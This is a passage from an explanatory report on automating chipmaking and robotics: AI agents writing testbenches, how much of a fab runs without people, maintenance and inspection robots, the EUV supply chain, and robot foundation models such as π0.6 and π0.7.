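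The evaluators then ran each testbench on a correct design and on ten versions with deliberate bugs. One buggy queue dropped any item that matched the previous one, so only a test that sent the same item twice in a row would reveal the bug. A buggy encryption circuit failed to reset its counter when a second message used the same key.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 20 of the 95 tasks (21%), and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 16. These were among the strongest models available in late 2026. A testbench failed if its model of correct behaviour made even one wrong prediction, so some of the failed testbenches may still have been useful to an engineer. Qian and colleagues also found that tests with high coverage, meaning that they exercised most of the design, didn't reliably catch bugs. A test can run a faulty part of the circuit without checking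 the output that would show the fault. In many failures, the agent started with an incomplete list of features, so it never planned the test it needed.

Mistakes at this stage are very expensive. Fabs print a chip's patterns with a set of masks, and Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set for a leading 2-nanometre process costs over $30 million. To fix a mistake, a chip company may have to buy new masks and wait for the fab again.

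More capable agents won't remove all of the delay either, because an agent that writes a test in seconds still has to wait for the simulation to finish. NVIDIA says its engineers spend years validating a design before manufacture, and that simulation and formal verification still depend heavily on the speed of ordinary processors.

### What engineers still do

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) documents how a human and AI agents divided the work on one project. The agents wrote and changed the RTL, did the detailed design and verified it. The records include 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and 4 runs on a physical board. The human set the goals, suggested directions such as running several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop.

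Verkor's experience was similar. For one network chip, the team gave the agent very detailed instructions on how to add a feature to an existing design. Krishna and colleagues call human review the main bottleneck, and the only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the important constraints before the agent starts. So agents do most of the design work in these projects, but they still need people to guide and check them. Faster agents may worsen the bottleneck for a while, because they produce more work for people to check.

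The companies that sell chip-design software are now building their own agents. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys plans to release a platform with seven specialised agents by the end of 2026. Its competitor Cadence has developed models for its own agents, and says these models produce results up to 30% better than a general-purpose model with up to five times the token efficiency (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*). These are vendors' claims about products that few customers have used. Since the vendors control the tools, their products should help with the tool mismatches that Deng's agents ran into, if they work well.

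### Robot bodies

Robot design has no equivalent of the RTL-to-GDSII flow used for chips. A chip designer can rely on a process design kit to predict how gates will behave, but a robot's performance depends on friction, impacts and bending parts, which are hard to simulate accurately. Even so, researchers have used algorithms to design robot bodies for decades.

In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used simulated evolution to design crawling robots out of bars, actuators and artificial neurons. Their program made random changes to the designs and kept the designs that travelled furthest. A 3D printer then made the plastic bodies, and people fitted the motors. The program determined each robot's shape and controller, working from the kinds of parts and the goal that people had chosen.

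More recent methods are much faster. In 2023 David Matthews and colleagues described a program that designed a walking robot within seconds on an ordinary computer. It started with a random shape without legs and calculated which changes to the body and its artificial muscles would make it move further in simulation. The design developed legs, although the team had not specified them. The team then cast the design in soft silicone and made it walk by pumping air in and out.

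The program optimised the body's shape and the position of its muscles only for walking across a flat surface. People had already decided what the robot would be made of and how its muscles would work, and they wrote the simulator and built the robot. A pump outside the body supplied the air, so the design didn't need a motor, a battery or a chip. A robot working in a mine or a fab would need all three, along with joints that last for years and hands that can use tools, and it would have to be cheap enough to build in large numbers.

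## How much of a chip factory runs without people?

In the newest fabs, machines do nearly all the routine work of moving, processing and measuring wafers. A large fab employs thousands of people, who maintain the machines, trace faults and get new processes started. Older fabs are much less automated, and in some, workers still push wafers between machines on carts.

### A wafer's route

In normal running, nobody touches the wafers in a leading fab. The wafers are 300 millimetres across and travel in sealed carriers, each holding up to 25. Vehicles on ceiling rails bring a carrier to the next machine, which fab engineers call a tool, and lower the carrier on a hoist. A robot arm inside the tool lifts out a wafer and moves it into a chamber for processing.

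A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over two or three months. It returns to the same kinds of tool for each layer, and other wafers need those tools too. Software called a manufacturing execution system tracks every carrier of wafers and sends each tool the right settings, known as a recipe. Dispatching software chooses which carrier goes next. It can't simply take them in order of arrival, because some wafers spoil if they wait too long between two steps, and switching a tool from one recipe to another wastes time.

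Measurement tools check samples along the way, and run-to-run control uses the results to correct the next run. Suppose a tool should deposit a film 100 nanometres thick. The software estimates that the film grows at 2.00 nanometres a second, so it runs the tool for 50 seconds. The film comes out at 104 nanometres, which means it grew at 2.08. Since one measurement can be misleading, the software moves its estimate only part of the way:

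new estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × old estimate

If w is 0.5, the new estimate is 2.04 nanometres a second and the next run lasts 49.0 seconds. With a higher w, the tool corrects for a real change sooner but also reacts more to measurement errors.

This works well when a tool drifts slowly. It can't fix a cracked part or a leaking seal, although software can often detect the fault and stop the tool. Dong-Ilbo's *‘AI 공장장’이 반도체 설계-제조 총괄… 숙련공 노하우도 익힌다* (2026) describes AI that does this with live sensor data. The newspaper also reports that SK hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, uses AI to decide which steps need measuring. Skipping the others reportedly let the same equipment handle 30 times as much, though nobody outside the company seems to have checked that figure.

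Many older fabs use 200-millimetre wafers and can't easily copy this system. Engel and Golra of Agileo Automation write that these fabs often lacked standard ways to define a tool's jobs and deliver carriers to it, which made it harder to cut the time a wafer spends in the fab. Newer 200-millimetre fabs are adopting the standards that 300-millimetre fabs use.

### Thousands of jobs around a nearly empty room

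People shed skin and fibres, and a single particle can ruin a chip, so designers of modern fabs had good reason to keep people off the production floor. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* describes humans as "barely present at all" in the cleanrooms of Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

Most of the staff work elsewhere on the site. Process engineers adjust recipes, yield engineers investigate why chips fail, and other teams supply pure water, gas and power. Technicians enter the cleanroom when a tool needs work. They also look after the sub-fab, which IBTimes Australia's *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* describes as the cramped space under the production floor that houses pumps, pipes and support equipment.

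TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 with plans for 20,000 wafers a month and more than 1,600 direct jobs, or about 12 wafers a month per employee. In 2024 the whole company shipped about 12.9 million wafers (converted to the 300-millimetre size) and had roughly 84,000 employees, or about 13 wafers a month per employee, although that headcount includes researchers and the staff of older fabs.

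A wafer has room for about sixty of the largest AI chips, so a fab needs very little labour per chip, but it still can't run without that labour. It also depends on contractors for part of its maintenance, and the company's headcount doesn't include them.

### What people still do

Some of the work people still do is simple. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* reports that even modern fabs need workers to move materials between floors and unpack products, because the existing transport systems can't do either. Moves between floors may become more common, since SK hynix is stacking production on three levels at its new fab in Yongin (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*).

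Fault diagnosis takes much more expertise. If chips near the edge of a wafer keep failing, the cause could lie in any of hundreds of steps. Engineers compare the histories of good and bad wafers, look for a tool that the bad ones have in common, and then test whether that tool is the cause. Chipmakers say AI is already speeding this up. SK hynix says it has cut the time it spends on maintenance and defect analysis by more than half (Kim, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 선언*). Even if that figure is accurate, somebody still has to replace the faulty part.

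New processes also need engineers to find settings for every step, and a change to one step can spoil the result of a much later one. The first wafers usually contain many bad chips, and it can take months of adjustment before most of them work. Engineers gain unwritten knowledge from this work, the kind Timothy B. Lee thinks would be very hard to recover.

SK Group, which owns SK hynix, is trying to record such knowledge before its experienced workers retire. Its "master craftsman" AI project collects sensor readings and alarm histories, along with the decisions experts made at the time. An expert may stop production one day and just keep watching on another, even when the situation looks the same, and the AI has to learn the difference. Dong-A Ilbo reports that the group is testing the system at its energy, chemical, shipbuilding and battery businesses. The project supports Ajeya Cotra's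 argument that companies will pay to train AI on what their workers know. But it would not help much if people suddenly disappeared, because the system learns by watching people who are still at work.

### Why maintenance is the hard part

Fabs have to schedule much of their maintenance before anything breaks. An etching tool, for example, uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to remove material from the wafer. The plasma also wears away the parts around the wafer and leaves residue on the chamber walls. The residue can flake off onto later wafers.

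To service the chamber, a technician stops the tool, clears out any toxic gas, lets in air and opens the lid. The technician then cleans the walls, replaces worn parts and tightens the bolts evenly so the chamber can hold a vacuum again. Before the tool returns to production, it has to pass a leak check and process test wafers successfully. Defective chips may be the only sign that a part is slightly misplaced.

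In 2024 Lam Research, an American company that makes etching tools, launched Dextro, a robot arm on a mobile base that does some of this work. It installs, secures and cleans consumable parts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. Notebookcheck reports that Dextro was working in several fabs at its launch, on 50 to 100 chambers that need maintenance every month, and that it is twice as precise as manual work. The precision figure is a claim about Lam's own product.

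Dextro has a big advantage over a general-purpose repair robot because Lam, which built it, also designed the tools it works on and knows where every bolt is and how tight it should be. But according to Lam's launch announcement, a technician or engineer guides the robot. Dextro therefore automates some steps of maintenance, while a person brings it to the tool and deals with anything unexpected. It would also need new procedures, and perhaps new attachments, to service another company's tools.

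Handling spare parts is another obstacle to automating maintenance. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, published a white paper on maintenance in April 2026. It estimates that over 97% of component logistics, meaning the packing, storage and delivery of parts, doesn't suit robots (Shim, *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler*). Even a robot that could change a part perfectly would need someone to unpack the part first. SEMI's working group on autonomous fabs has chosen to start with parts-carrying robots and standard packaging, and to move on to full maintenance later (Shim, *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group*).

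Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* describes a 2025 survey of 79 representatives of companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average, they expected automated maintenance to take another 8.23 years, and about half said ten years.

SEMI blames the delay on missing standards rather than technology, which is only partly convincing. SEMI writes standards, so it has an interest in this explanation. Robots need specially designed parts and tools largely because they lack the dexterity and judgement that let technicians work with today's packaging and bolts. Better standards would still help, but mostly with new equipment, and fabs keep their existing machines for many years.

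Maintenance also limits how long a fab could run on its own. If everybody left, every chamber serviced monthly would be overdue within a month. Most wouldn't fail immediately, and software could send wafers to the tools that still worked. But a wafer takes two or three months to get through the fab, so one started on the day people left would probably never yield working chips.

### Robots that inspect and carry

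Most of the fab robots that companies announced in 2026 don't repair anything. The best-documented are two four-legged Spot robots that patrol the sub-fab at the Singapore site of GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker. Spot's maker, Boston Dynamics (2026), said in a November press release that the pair had walked nearly 900 kilometres since April and completed more than 90,000 inspections, with a 99% mission success rate. That is about 400 inspections a day.

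These are the companies' own numbers, and neither company defines a mission or explains what happened in the other 1%. If a mission were a round of 50 inspections, the robots would have failed 18 of about 1,800 missions. That would be an excellent record with a person nearby to help, but an unstaffed site would need another way to recover a failed robot.

An inspection also produces only a reading or a picture, so if Spot finds an overheating pump, a person has to repair it. GlobalFoundries plans to use Spot at sites in New York, Vermont and Germany as well as Singapore, and to more than double its latest batch of 875 routine inspections. It will also test Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, from early 2027. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* reports that one purpose of the trial is to identify suitable tasks, so the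 companies don't yet know which jobs Atlas could do.

STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, has a larger plan for humanoids. In March 2026 its head of manufacturing, Thomas Morgenstern, showed a video of a robot placing a wafer carrier into a machine. He said the robot was the company's first and that the company expected to have more than a hundred "in the next couple of years", as Vifflin reported for Reuters. Amadore gives the end of 2027 as the target in *STMicroelectronics brings humanoids to chip factories*.

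The robot is a version of RoBee, made by the Italian company Oversonic Robotics (2025), and works at a plant in Malta that packages and tests finished chips. STMicroelectronics mainly wants it for jobs that people dislike, such as cleaning machine parts while they are still hot, which involves dangerous chemicals and heavy protective clothing. Cleaning parts is closer to maintenance than carrying things is, though it is much easier than working out why a part failed. The company says nobody controls the robot remotely, but it hasn't published how often the robot needs help.

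Morgenstern also said that one humanoid could replace three out of four shifts. At that rate, a hundred humanoids would cover the shifts of 300 workers, far fewer than the 5,000 departures STMicroelectronics had proposed in an earlier restructuring plan.

Humanoids make more sense in an old fab than in a new one. In a modern fab, ceiling-rail systems already do most of the carrying, and they do it faster than humanoids would. An old building may have no room for rails, but a robot that walks or rolls can use the same aisles and machines as the workers. An automation engineer at GlobalFoundries similarly says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* that robots can extend the useful life of existing plants.

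Even charging the robots is a problem, because makers use different batteries and chargers. Samsung, SK hynix and the American memory maker Micron are discussing a common standard, so that a fab wouldn't need a separate charging station for each model. Later, the fab's production software could schedule charging for quiet periods. As of November 2026, the talks involved only working-level staff and had produced no approved specification or schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026).

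Samsung has made repair its goal more clearly than any other chipmaker. On 1 September 2026 it set up a permanent team to develop robots for its fabs. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that preventive maintenance is expected to be the first target. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the team is still collecting data and deciding where robots will travel and how to store parts for them. Since each type of tool has its own layout and maintenance procedure, Samsung also has to standardise the work before robots can do it.

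That makes one of Samsung's earlier claims hard to interpret. At a conference in March, the company showed a video in which a mobile robot brings parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid inspects it. An executive said the system of AI agents and robots cuts recovery time to about a third of what it was (Asia Business Daily, *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids*, 2026). If the robots' routes were still undecided six months later, the figure probably describes the diagnostic software or a simulation.

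### Dates for a fab without people

SK hynix has made the boldest promise. In February 2026 Dong-A Ilbo reported that the company's Yongin fab would open in 2027 as its first "fully autonomous" one, with AI running all operations without human intervention. In the company's existing fabs, AI did little more than optimise processes. A month later, an SK hynix vice president gave 2030 as the date for an autonomous fab. Both dates could be right if the fab opens in 2027 with a normal staff and automates more of their work over the following years.

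Samsung has also set 2030 as its target for turning all its factories into "AI-powered autonomous factories". Neither company has said how many people would remain on site or on call. Their plans focus on software that makes operating decisions and robots that supply parts and handle chemicals, so a fab could meet the target and still have a large maintenance staff.

The survey is another reason to doubt both companies' deadline. Its estimate of 8.23 years from the summer of 2025 falls in late 2033, more than three years later, and Samsung and SK hynix were among the companies surveyed. Firms have reasons to announce ambitious dates at an AI conference, while the respondents had less reason to exaggerate. But they answered before a year of rapid progress in AI and might give an earlier date now. It seems plausible that fabs will automate most operating decisions by 2030, but not that they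 will also automate their own repairs by then.

Elon Musk announced Terafab, the largest new project, in March 2026 as a joint venture of Tesla and SpaceX. It would make logic and memory chips, package and test them, and produce its own lithography masks in one building, but it is not presented as unmanned. Musk argues that this would let engineers make a chip, test it and revise the mask without shipping wafers between sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. He guesses that about a quarter of the computing power Terafab produces would go into Tesla's Optimus humanoids, so the project would link two stages of the loop, chips and robots, within one group of companies.

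The companies expect the first phase, in Grimes County, Texas, to cost $16.8 billion and create at least 3,000 jobs. Musk says it is the first of ten phases and that the number of jobs will be "much higher over time", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Eyes Weekly Comeback As Elon Musk Touts Terafab’s Colossal Scale*. Manufacturing Today's *Tesla’s Terafab signals a new era in factory automation* gives an initial target of 100,000 wafers a month. That target comes from an earlier version of the plan, and Musk's remarks suggest a fab of that size would employ more than 3,000 people. If 3,000 were enough, each would account for 33 wafers a month, well over twice TSMC's figure.

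At the end of November 2026, Terafab was a building site. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, has photographs of the first structures going up. According to the report, a research site in Austin is due to produce a working test chip in mid-2027, and mass production is due to start in the third quarter of 2028. That schedule looks very tight. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst who is optimistic about the project, says the most complex equipment can take two years to deliver and another year to qualify. Such equipment ordered in August 2026, when Terafab was still in talks with suppliers, might not be ready until August 2029.

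## Who makes the equipment and pure materials for chip factories?

A fab that ran without people would still depend on other factories for its machines, silicon and chemicals. Some of these inputs come from only a few companies, and making them takes a lot of skilled work. The hardest to replace is probably the EUV lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on leading chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

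### Inside an EUV machine

An EUV machine shines extreme ultraviolet light on a mask, and mirrors project a shrunken image of the mask's pattern onto the wafer. The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the best older machines. Air and glass absorb this light, which explains much of the machine's complexity.

To make EUV light, a generator fires droplets of tin into a vacuum chamber, 60,000 a second in the latest version. One laser pulse expands each droplet, and a second heats it to about 220,000°C, turning it into a plasma that emits the light. The German company TRUMPF makes the laser, which amplifies each pulse more than 10,000 times. TRUMPF (2025) says its newest laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tonnes.

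Mirrors then carry the light to the mask and on to the wafer. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* explains that each mirror has up to 100 layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and reflects up to 70% of the light. After ten such reflections, less than 3% would be left, so the source has to be very powerful. The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth. Kaiser (2019) gives the example of a bump of 50 picometres, less than the width of an atom, on a mirror 450 millimetres across. If the mirror were the size of Germany, the bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high.

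ZEISS grinds and polishes each mirror, corrects its shape with a beam of ions and then coats it. The company measures the surface and repeats the polishing until it is within tolerance, according to slides by Bihr (2022). Mirrors for ASML's newest "High-NA" machines, which print finer details, take months to make. To measure them, ZEISS had to build a vacuum chamber that weighs over 150 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts. It is the most complex machine the company has ever made, according to ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV lithography*. A closed loop would also have to produce this machine and everything needed to make its parts.

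The mask and the wafer ride on moving platforms called stages, which have to keep them aligned to within about a nanometre. At this accuracy, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. The current standard machine processes 220 wafers an hour. The light travels through a vacuum, with a little hydrogen added to keep tin from building up on the mirror nearest the source.

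The number of parts in the whole machine is uncertain. Penn's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country* gives the usual figure of about 100,000, and ZEISS counts another 35,000 in the optics of a standard machine. The usual figure may leave out the laser, which normally stands on the floor below. If it does, the total would be more than 550,000.

### Building and installing it

ASML buys about 80% of the machine's materials and parts from other companies. The 5,100 suppliers in Penn's title are all of ASML's suppliers, including those whose goods and services are unrelated to its products. ASML says about 900 of them supply parts and modules for its products. ZEISS is the only supplier of the optics, and ASML says it would effectively have to stop doing business if ZEISS couldn't supply them for a long time. ZEISS works with about 1,200 companies of its own.

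In 2025 ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV lithography machines, four of them High-NA. The small number of machines limits how fast chipmakers can add capacity for the most advanced chips.

Each machine travels to the customer on three Boeing 747 cargo planes, according to Raaijmakers in *Doing nothing is not an option*. An unsigned web page, *One machine. One supply chain. No second source*, says that 250 engineers then take six months to install it. If all 250 worked full time, that would be 125 person-years per machine, or 6,000 a year for 48 machines, but ASML has only about 10,000 customer support employees, who also look after thousands of machines already in fabs. So 250 is more likely to be the largest crew at any one time, or the total number of people who work on the installation.

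Schilling reports in *The reliability of our products is crucial* that TRUMPF has a service network of more than 500 people to install the laser. TRUMPF also trains ASML's employees, who can then do over 95% of the servicing themselves, but it has to send its own experts for the rest.

### Silicon, quartz and chemicals

The materials are simpler than the machines, but they have to be extremely pure. To make polysilicon, the raw material for wafers, producers first heat quartz with carbon in an electric furnace, which gives silicon about 99% pure. They turn this into a liquid called trichlorosilane and distil it to remove impurities. They then pass the vapour with hydrogen over rods heated to about 1,100°C, and pure silicon builds up on the rods. The best grades contain about one foreign atom in 100 billion.

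China makes most of the world's polysilicon, but nearly all of it goes into solar panels, which tolerate more impurities. A few companies, including Wacker in Germany, Hemlock in the United States and Tokuyama in Japan, make most of the chip-grade material. The distillation runs continuously, with operators watching from a control room. The reactors work in batches, and workers have to open each one, take out the rods and break them into chunks, traditionally with hammers, without contaminating them. This looks fairly easy to automate compared with polishing an EUV mirror.

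Wafer makers melt the chunks in a quartz crucible and slowly pull out a single crystal, which they slice into wafers. The crucible touches the molten silicon for days and gradually dissolves into it, so its inner surface has to be very pure as well. The crucible usually cracks when it cools, and the next crystal then needs a new one.

Most of the quartz for those inner surfaces comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, where two companies mine it. Estimates of the area's share of world supply range from 70 to 90%. Hurricane Helene stopped both companies' operations in September 2024, but production began to resume within weeks and chipmakers avoided a serious shortage. Manufacturers can also make synthetic quartz at a higher cost. Losing Spruce Pine's supply could therefore disrupt chipmaking for a few months, but it wouldn't permanently prevent a closed loop.

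Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, is a harder case because each recipe suits a particular process. Japanese companies make around 90% of it. They mix it in batches, filter it repeatedly and test it, and a chipmaker may spend months qualifying a new supplier. In early 2019, one bad batch ruined so many wafers at a TSMC fab that the company estimated it lost about $550 million in revenue that quarter. A photoresist plant could run with few people but would still need experts to find out what went wrong with a bad batch.

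Process gases are often by-products of other industries. The lasers in many older lithography machines need neon, which makes up only 18 parts per million of air, so producers collect it at large plants that already separate air to supply oxygen to steelworks. Two companies in Ukraine purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon until the Russian invasion of 2022 stopped them. Chipmakers got by with stocks, recycling and other suppliers. A closed loop would need either a steel industry large enough to supply the neon or air-separation plants built just for neon.

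These examples suggest that a concentrated supply can still be replaceable. Substitutes for the quartz and neon were known, and other people knew how to produce them. The EUV machine, however, has no substitute that performs as well, and very few people know how to make one.

### Knowledge that isn't written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but haven't written down, and sometimes can't. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it in the early 1970s by following laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, a much simpler relative of the one TRUMPF makes. He found that no laboratory succeeded using published papers alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

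Chip companies have taken the problem seriously for decades. Under Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy, engineers opening a new fab reproduce even details that have no known effect on the chips. This makes sense if nobody is sure which details matter.

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the best recent test of how well this knowledge transfers to another country. The company planned to start production in 2024, but in 2023 it moved the date to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to Arizona and trained hundreds of American engineers in Taiwan. In 2024 about half of the site's roughly 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. Production of 4-nanometre chips began at the end of that year, before the revised date. The head of TSMC's American business said the share of working chips in early production was about four percentage points higher than at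 comparable fabs in Taiwan.

That yield is a company claim, but it suggests that TSMC moved the knowledge in about three and a half years of building and training. Permits, labour disputes and a lack of local contractors also contributed to the delay, and these had little to do with tacit knowledge. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, went from the start of construction to mass production in less than three years, although it makes older chips that are easier to make.

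ASML says that engineers with the right expertise are scarce, that it usually can't hire them from other industries, and that more complex products mean longer learning curves. Yet it also reports that 52% of its employees have been there for less than five years. Newcomers can evidently learn to do much of the work, as long as experienced people are there to teach them.

Starting without such teachers is slower. In 2001 ASML assigned a small group to build a prototype EUV machine, and ASML's *Making EUV* records that the first prototypes shipped in 2006. The first machine for high-volume manufacturing didn't ship until 2018. A newcomer today would at least know that the approach works. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. The team included former ASML engineers, who brought some of the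 knowledge with them.

None of these cases shows what would happen if an AI had all the documents and data but no experienced people to ask, which is the situation Timothy B. Lee worries about. To work out the missing knowledge itself, the AI would need time on real machines, and an experiment on a mirror or wafer can take weeks however fast the AI thinks.

### Could the loop use older chips?

A loop could avoid EUV by making older types of chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These use longer wavelengths, so they can use glass lenses and don't need a vacuum. ASML sold 279 DUV machines in 2025, almost six times as many as its EUV machines, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also make them. Chinese chipmakers, which can't buy EUV machines, have built a large industry on DUV equipment. They received 33% of the tools ASML sold in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects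 USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

DUV machines can print finer patterns if a fab splits one layer between several masks and exposes the wafer several times. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process worked this way. The extra exposures require extra etching and deposition, so the fab needs more of its other tools and has more chances to make a mistake.

Three NVIDIA chips show roughly how much computing speed is lost. All have about the same area of silicon, and the figures are NVIDIA's peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second.

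| Chip | Process | EUV | Speed | Power (watts) | Speed per watt | Chips to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | No | 125 | 300 | 0.42 | 7.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | No | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 3.2 |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm class | Yes | 989 | 700 | 1.41 | 1 |

So going back to the A100 would reduce computing per watt by a little under half, and going back to the V100 would reduce it by 70%. The number of chips is the bigger problem, because a loop that made V100s would need about eight large chips to match each H100, and so about eight times as many wafers if yields were equal.

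Better design accounts for part of the difference between these chips, so a loop could recover some of the loss through design. Google's first AI accelerator, built on a 28-nanometre process, could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 75 watts. That is over 40% of the H100's peak per watt for the same kind of arithmetic. But it could run trained models, not train them, and its memory was about a hundred times slower than the H100's, which would make it very slow on today's large language models.

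Chips made on much older processes would use far more energy. A transistor's switching energy is roughly proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage. A 350-nanometre process from the 1990s ran at about 3.3 volts, and a 28-nanometre process runs at about 0.9 volts. If capacitance shrinks in proportion to feature size, the older transistor uses (350/28) × (3.3/0.9)², or about 170 times as much energy per switch. That rules out the older process for large AI models, but not for the motor controllers, power supplies and sensors that robots and factories need in huge numbers.

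The most practical version of a simpler loop would probably make its AI chips on a 7-nanometre process and everything else on older ones. This would eliminate the tin droplets and EUV mirrors, but the loop would still need precision lenses, moving stages, photoresist, chip-grade silicon and crucibles, and it would use more neon.

Old machines are also hard to maintain. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 lithography system in the early 1990s, and nearly all of the machines it sold are still running. The company wants to support them until at least 2035. Some of their electronics are obsolete, suppliers have stopped supporting certain parts, and the engineers who knew the machines best are retiring. ASML has had to recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer its own machines to keep them working.

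## What physical work can robots do, and how reliably?

Robots are excellent at repeating one movement when every part arrives in the same place. People still do most of the jobs that vary, such as unpacking spare parts or replacing a worn component inside a chipmaking tool. Robots controlled by neural networks have begun to handle some variety. In their makers' tests, the best often succeed more than 90% of the time at tasks they have practised and 60 to 80% at new ones. These robots are usually slower than people, and few have worked for long outside a laboratory.

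### Programmed arms and learned control

About five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most are arms that weld, paint or move parts along a path that an engineer has programmed. Such an arm can return to the same point to within a fraction of a millimetre, thousands of times a day. But if a part is two centimetres out of place, the arm misses it unless engineers have added a camera and programmed a response. Factories get around this by holding parts in fixtures, which works well for a product that stays the same for years but helps much less with repairs, because breakdowns vary.

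A robot foundation model replaces the programmed path with a neural network trained on many tasks and robots. Most current ones are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in words, and produce the next few movements. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Understanding AI), Timothy B. Lee traces them to Google's RT-2 model of July 2023. Google took a language model that could also interpret images and trained it to output robot actions. In one test, researchers put a can of Coke near photos of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. She appeared nowhere in the robot data, so the model must have recognised her from its web training data.

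RT-2 learned what objects look like from data on the web, but the web contains very little about how hard to squeeze them or what to do when they slip. Robots have to learn that from experience.

### Learning from people, then from mistakes

Training usually starts with teleoperation. A person moves a pair of control arms, the robot copies the movement, and a computer records the camera images and the commands. At 50 commands a second, a three-minute demonstration gives the network 9,000 examples of what to do next.

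A robot that learns only by imitating a person will rarely do better than that person. Expert demonstrations also contain few mistakes, so a robot that misses a grasp may end up in a situation that no demonstration covers, and its next movement may make things worse.

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has its robots practise as well. *π*0.6* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts, an operator takes over when things go wrong.
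2. People judge whether each attempt succeeded.
3. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the robot succeeds.
4. The company uses these estimates to mark each recorded action as better or worse than a set threshold. It always marks the operator's corrections as good.
5. The main model trains on all the recordings, including the bad ones. When the robot goes to work, the company asks the model only for the good kind of action.

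Suppose the second network estimates that 1,000 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 900. The estimate fell by 100 in only 50 steps, so those actions probably count as good. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and the estimate had risen to 1,100, the actions would count as bad.

The team tested this on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes for a factory. The robot practised with the boxes in two rounds, each with 600 attempts on its own and 360 with an operator ready to step in. The final model folded and labelled a box within ten minutes in about 90% of attempts. It also succeeded more than 90% of the time at making a double espresso and at folding T-shirts and shorts, with a limit of 200 seconds for each. Button-up shirts were harder. Practice more than doubled the robot's hourly output of espressos and mixed laundry items, and roughly halved its failures.

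These limits are generous. A person can fold a T-shirt in well under a minute, and a barista takes about a minute to make an espresso.

The company's next model can also learn from mediocre data. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) labelled their recordings with the speed of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. They could then ask the robot for fast, top-quality work without mistakes. In a laundry experiment, adding poorer recordings sometimes made a model without these labels worse, while the model with labels kept improving. This could matter a great deal as more robots go to work, because they will produce recordings of mediocre attempts at almost no cost.

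### A slow planner and a fast controller

A large neural network can store more knowledge than a small one but takes longer to respond, and a robot has only a fraction of a second to tighten its grip on a slipping cup. Many systems therefore divide the work between a large network and a small one. In Helix, which the American humanoid maker Figure described in February 2025, a model with 7 billion parameters interpreted the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a controller with 80 million parameters adjusted the robot's movements 200 times a second.

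Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has more layers. A planner breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller steps, such as opening the fridge door. An image generator can then produce a picture of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later. The controller uses all this to produce 50 movement commands at a time, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before the controller uses new camera images to produce the next set. On most of the company's robots, this happens every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

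One advantage of a separate planner is that people can teach it by talking. According to Ai and colleagues, just asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work because the job has too many stages, but a person could talk it through them with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then trained the planner on those instructions. On five new tasks, the robot did about as well alone as it had with a person coaching it, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements. A language model might also be able to do the coaching, which would remove one of the jobs people still do in training robots.

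### How well do the skills transfer?

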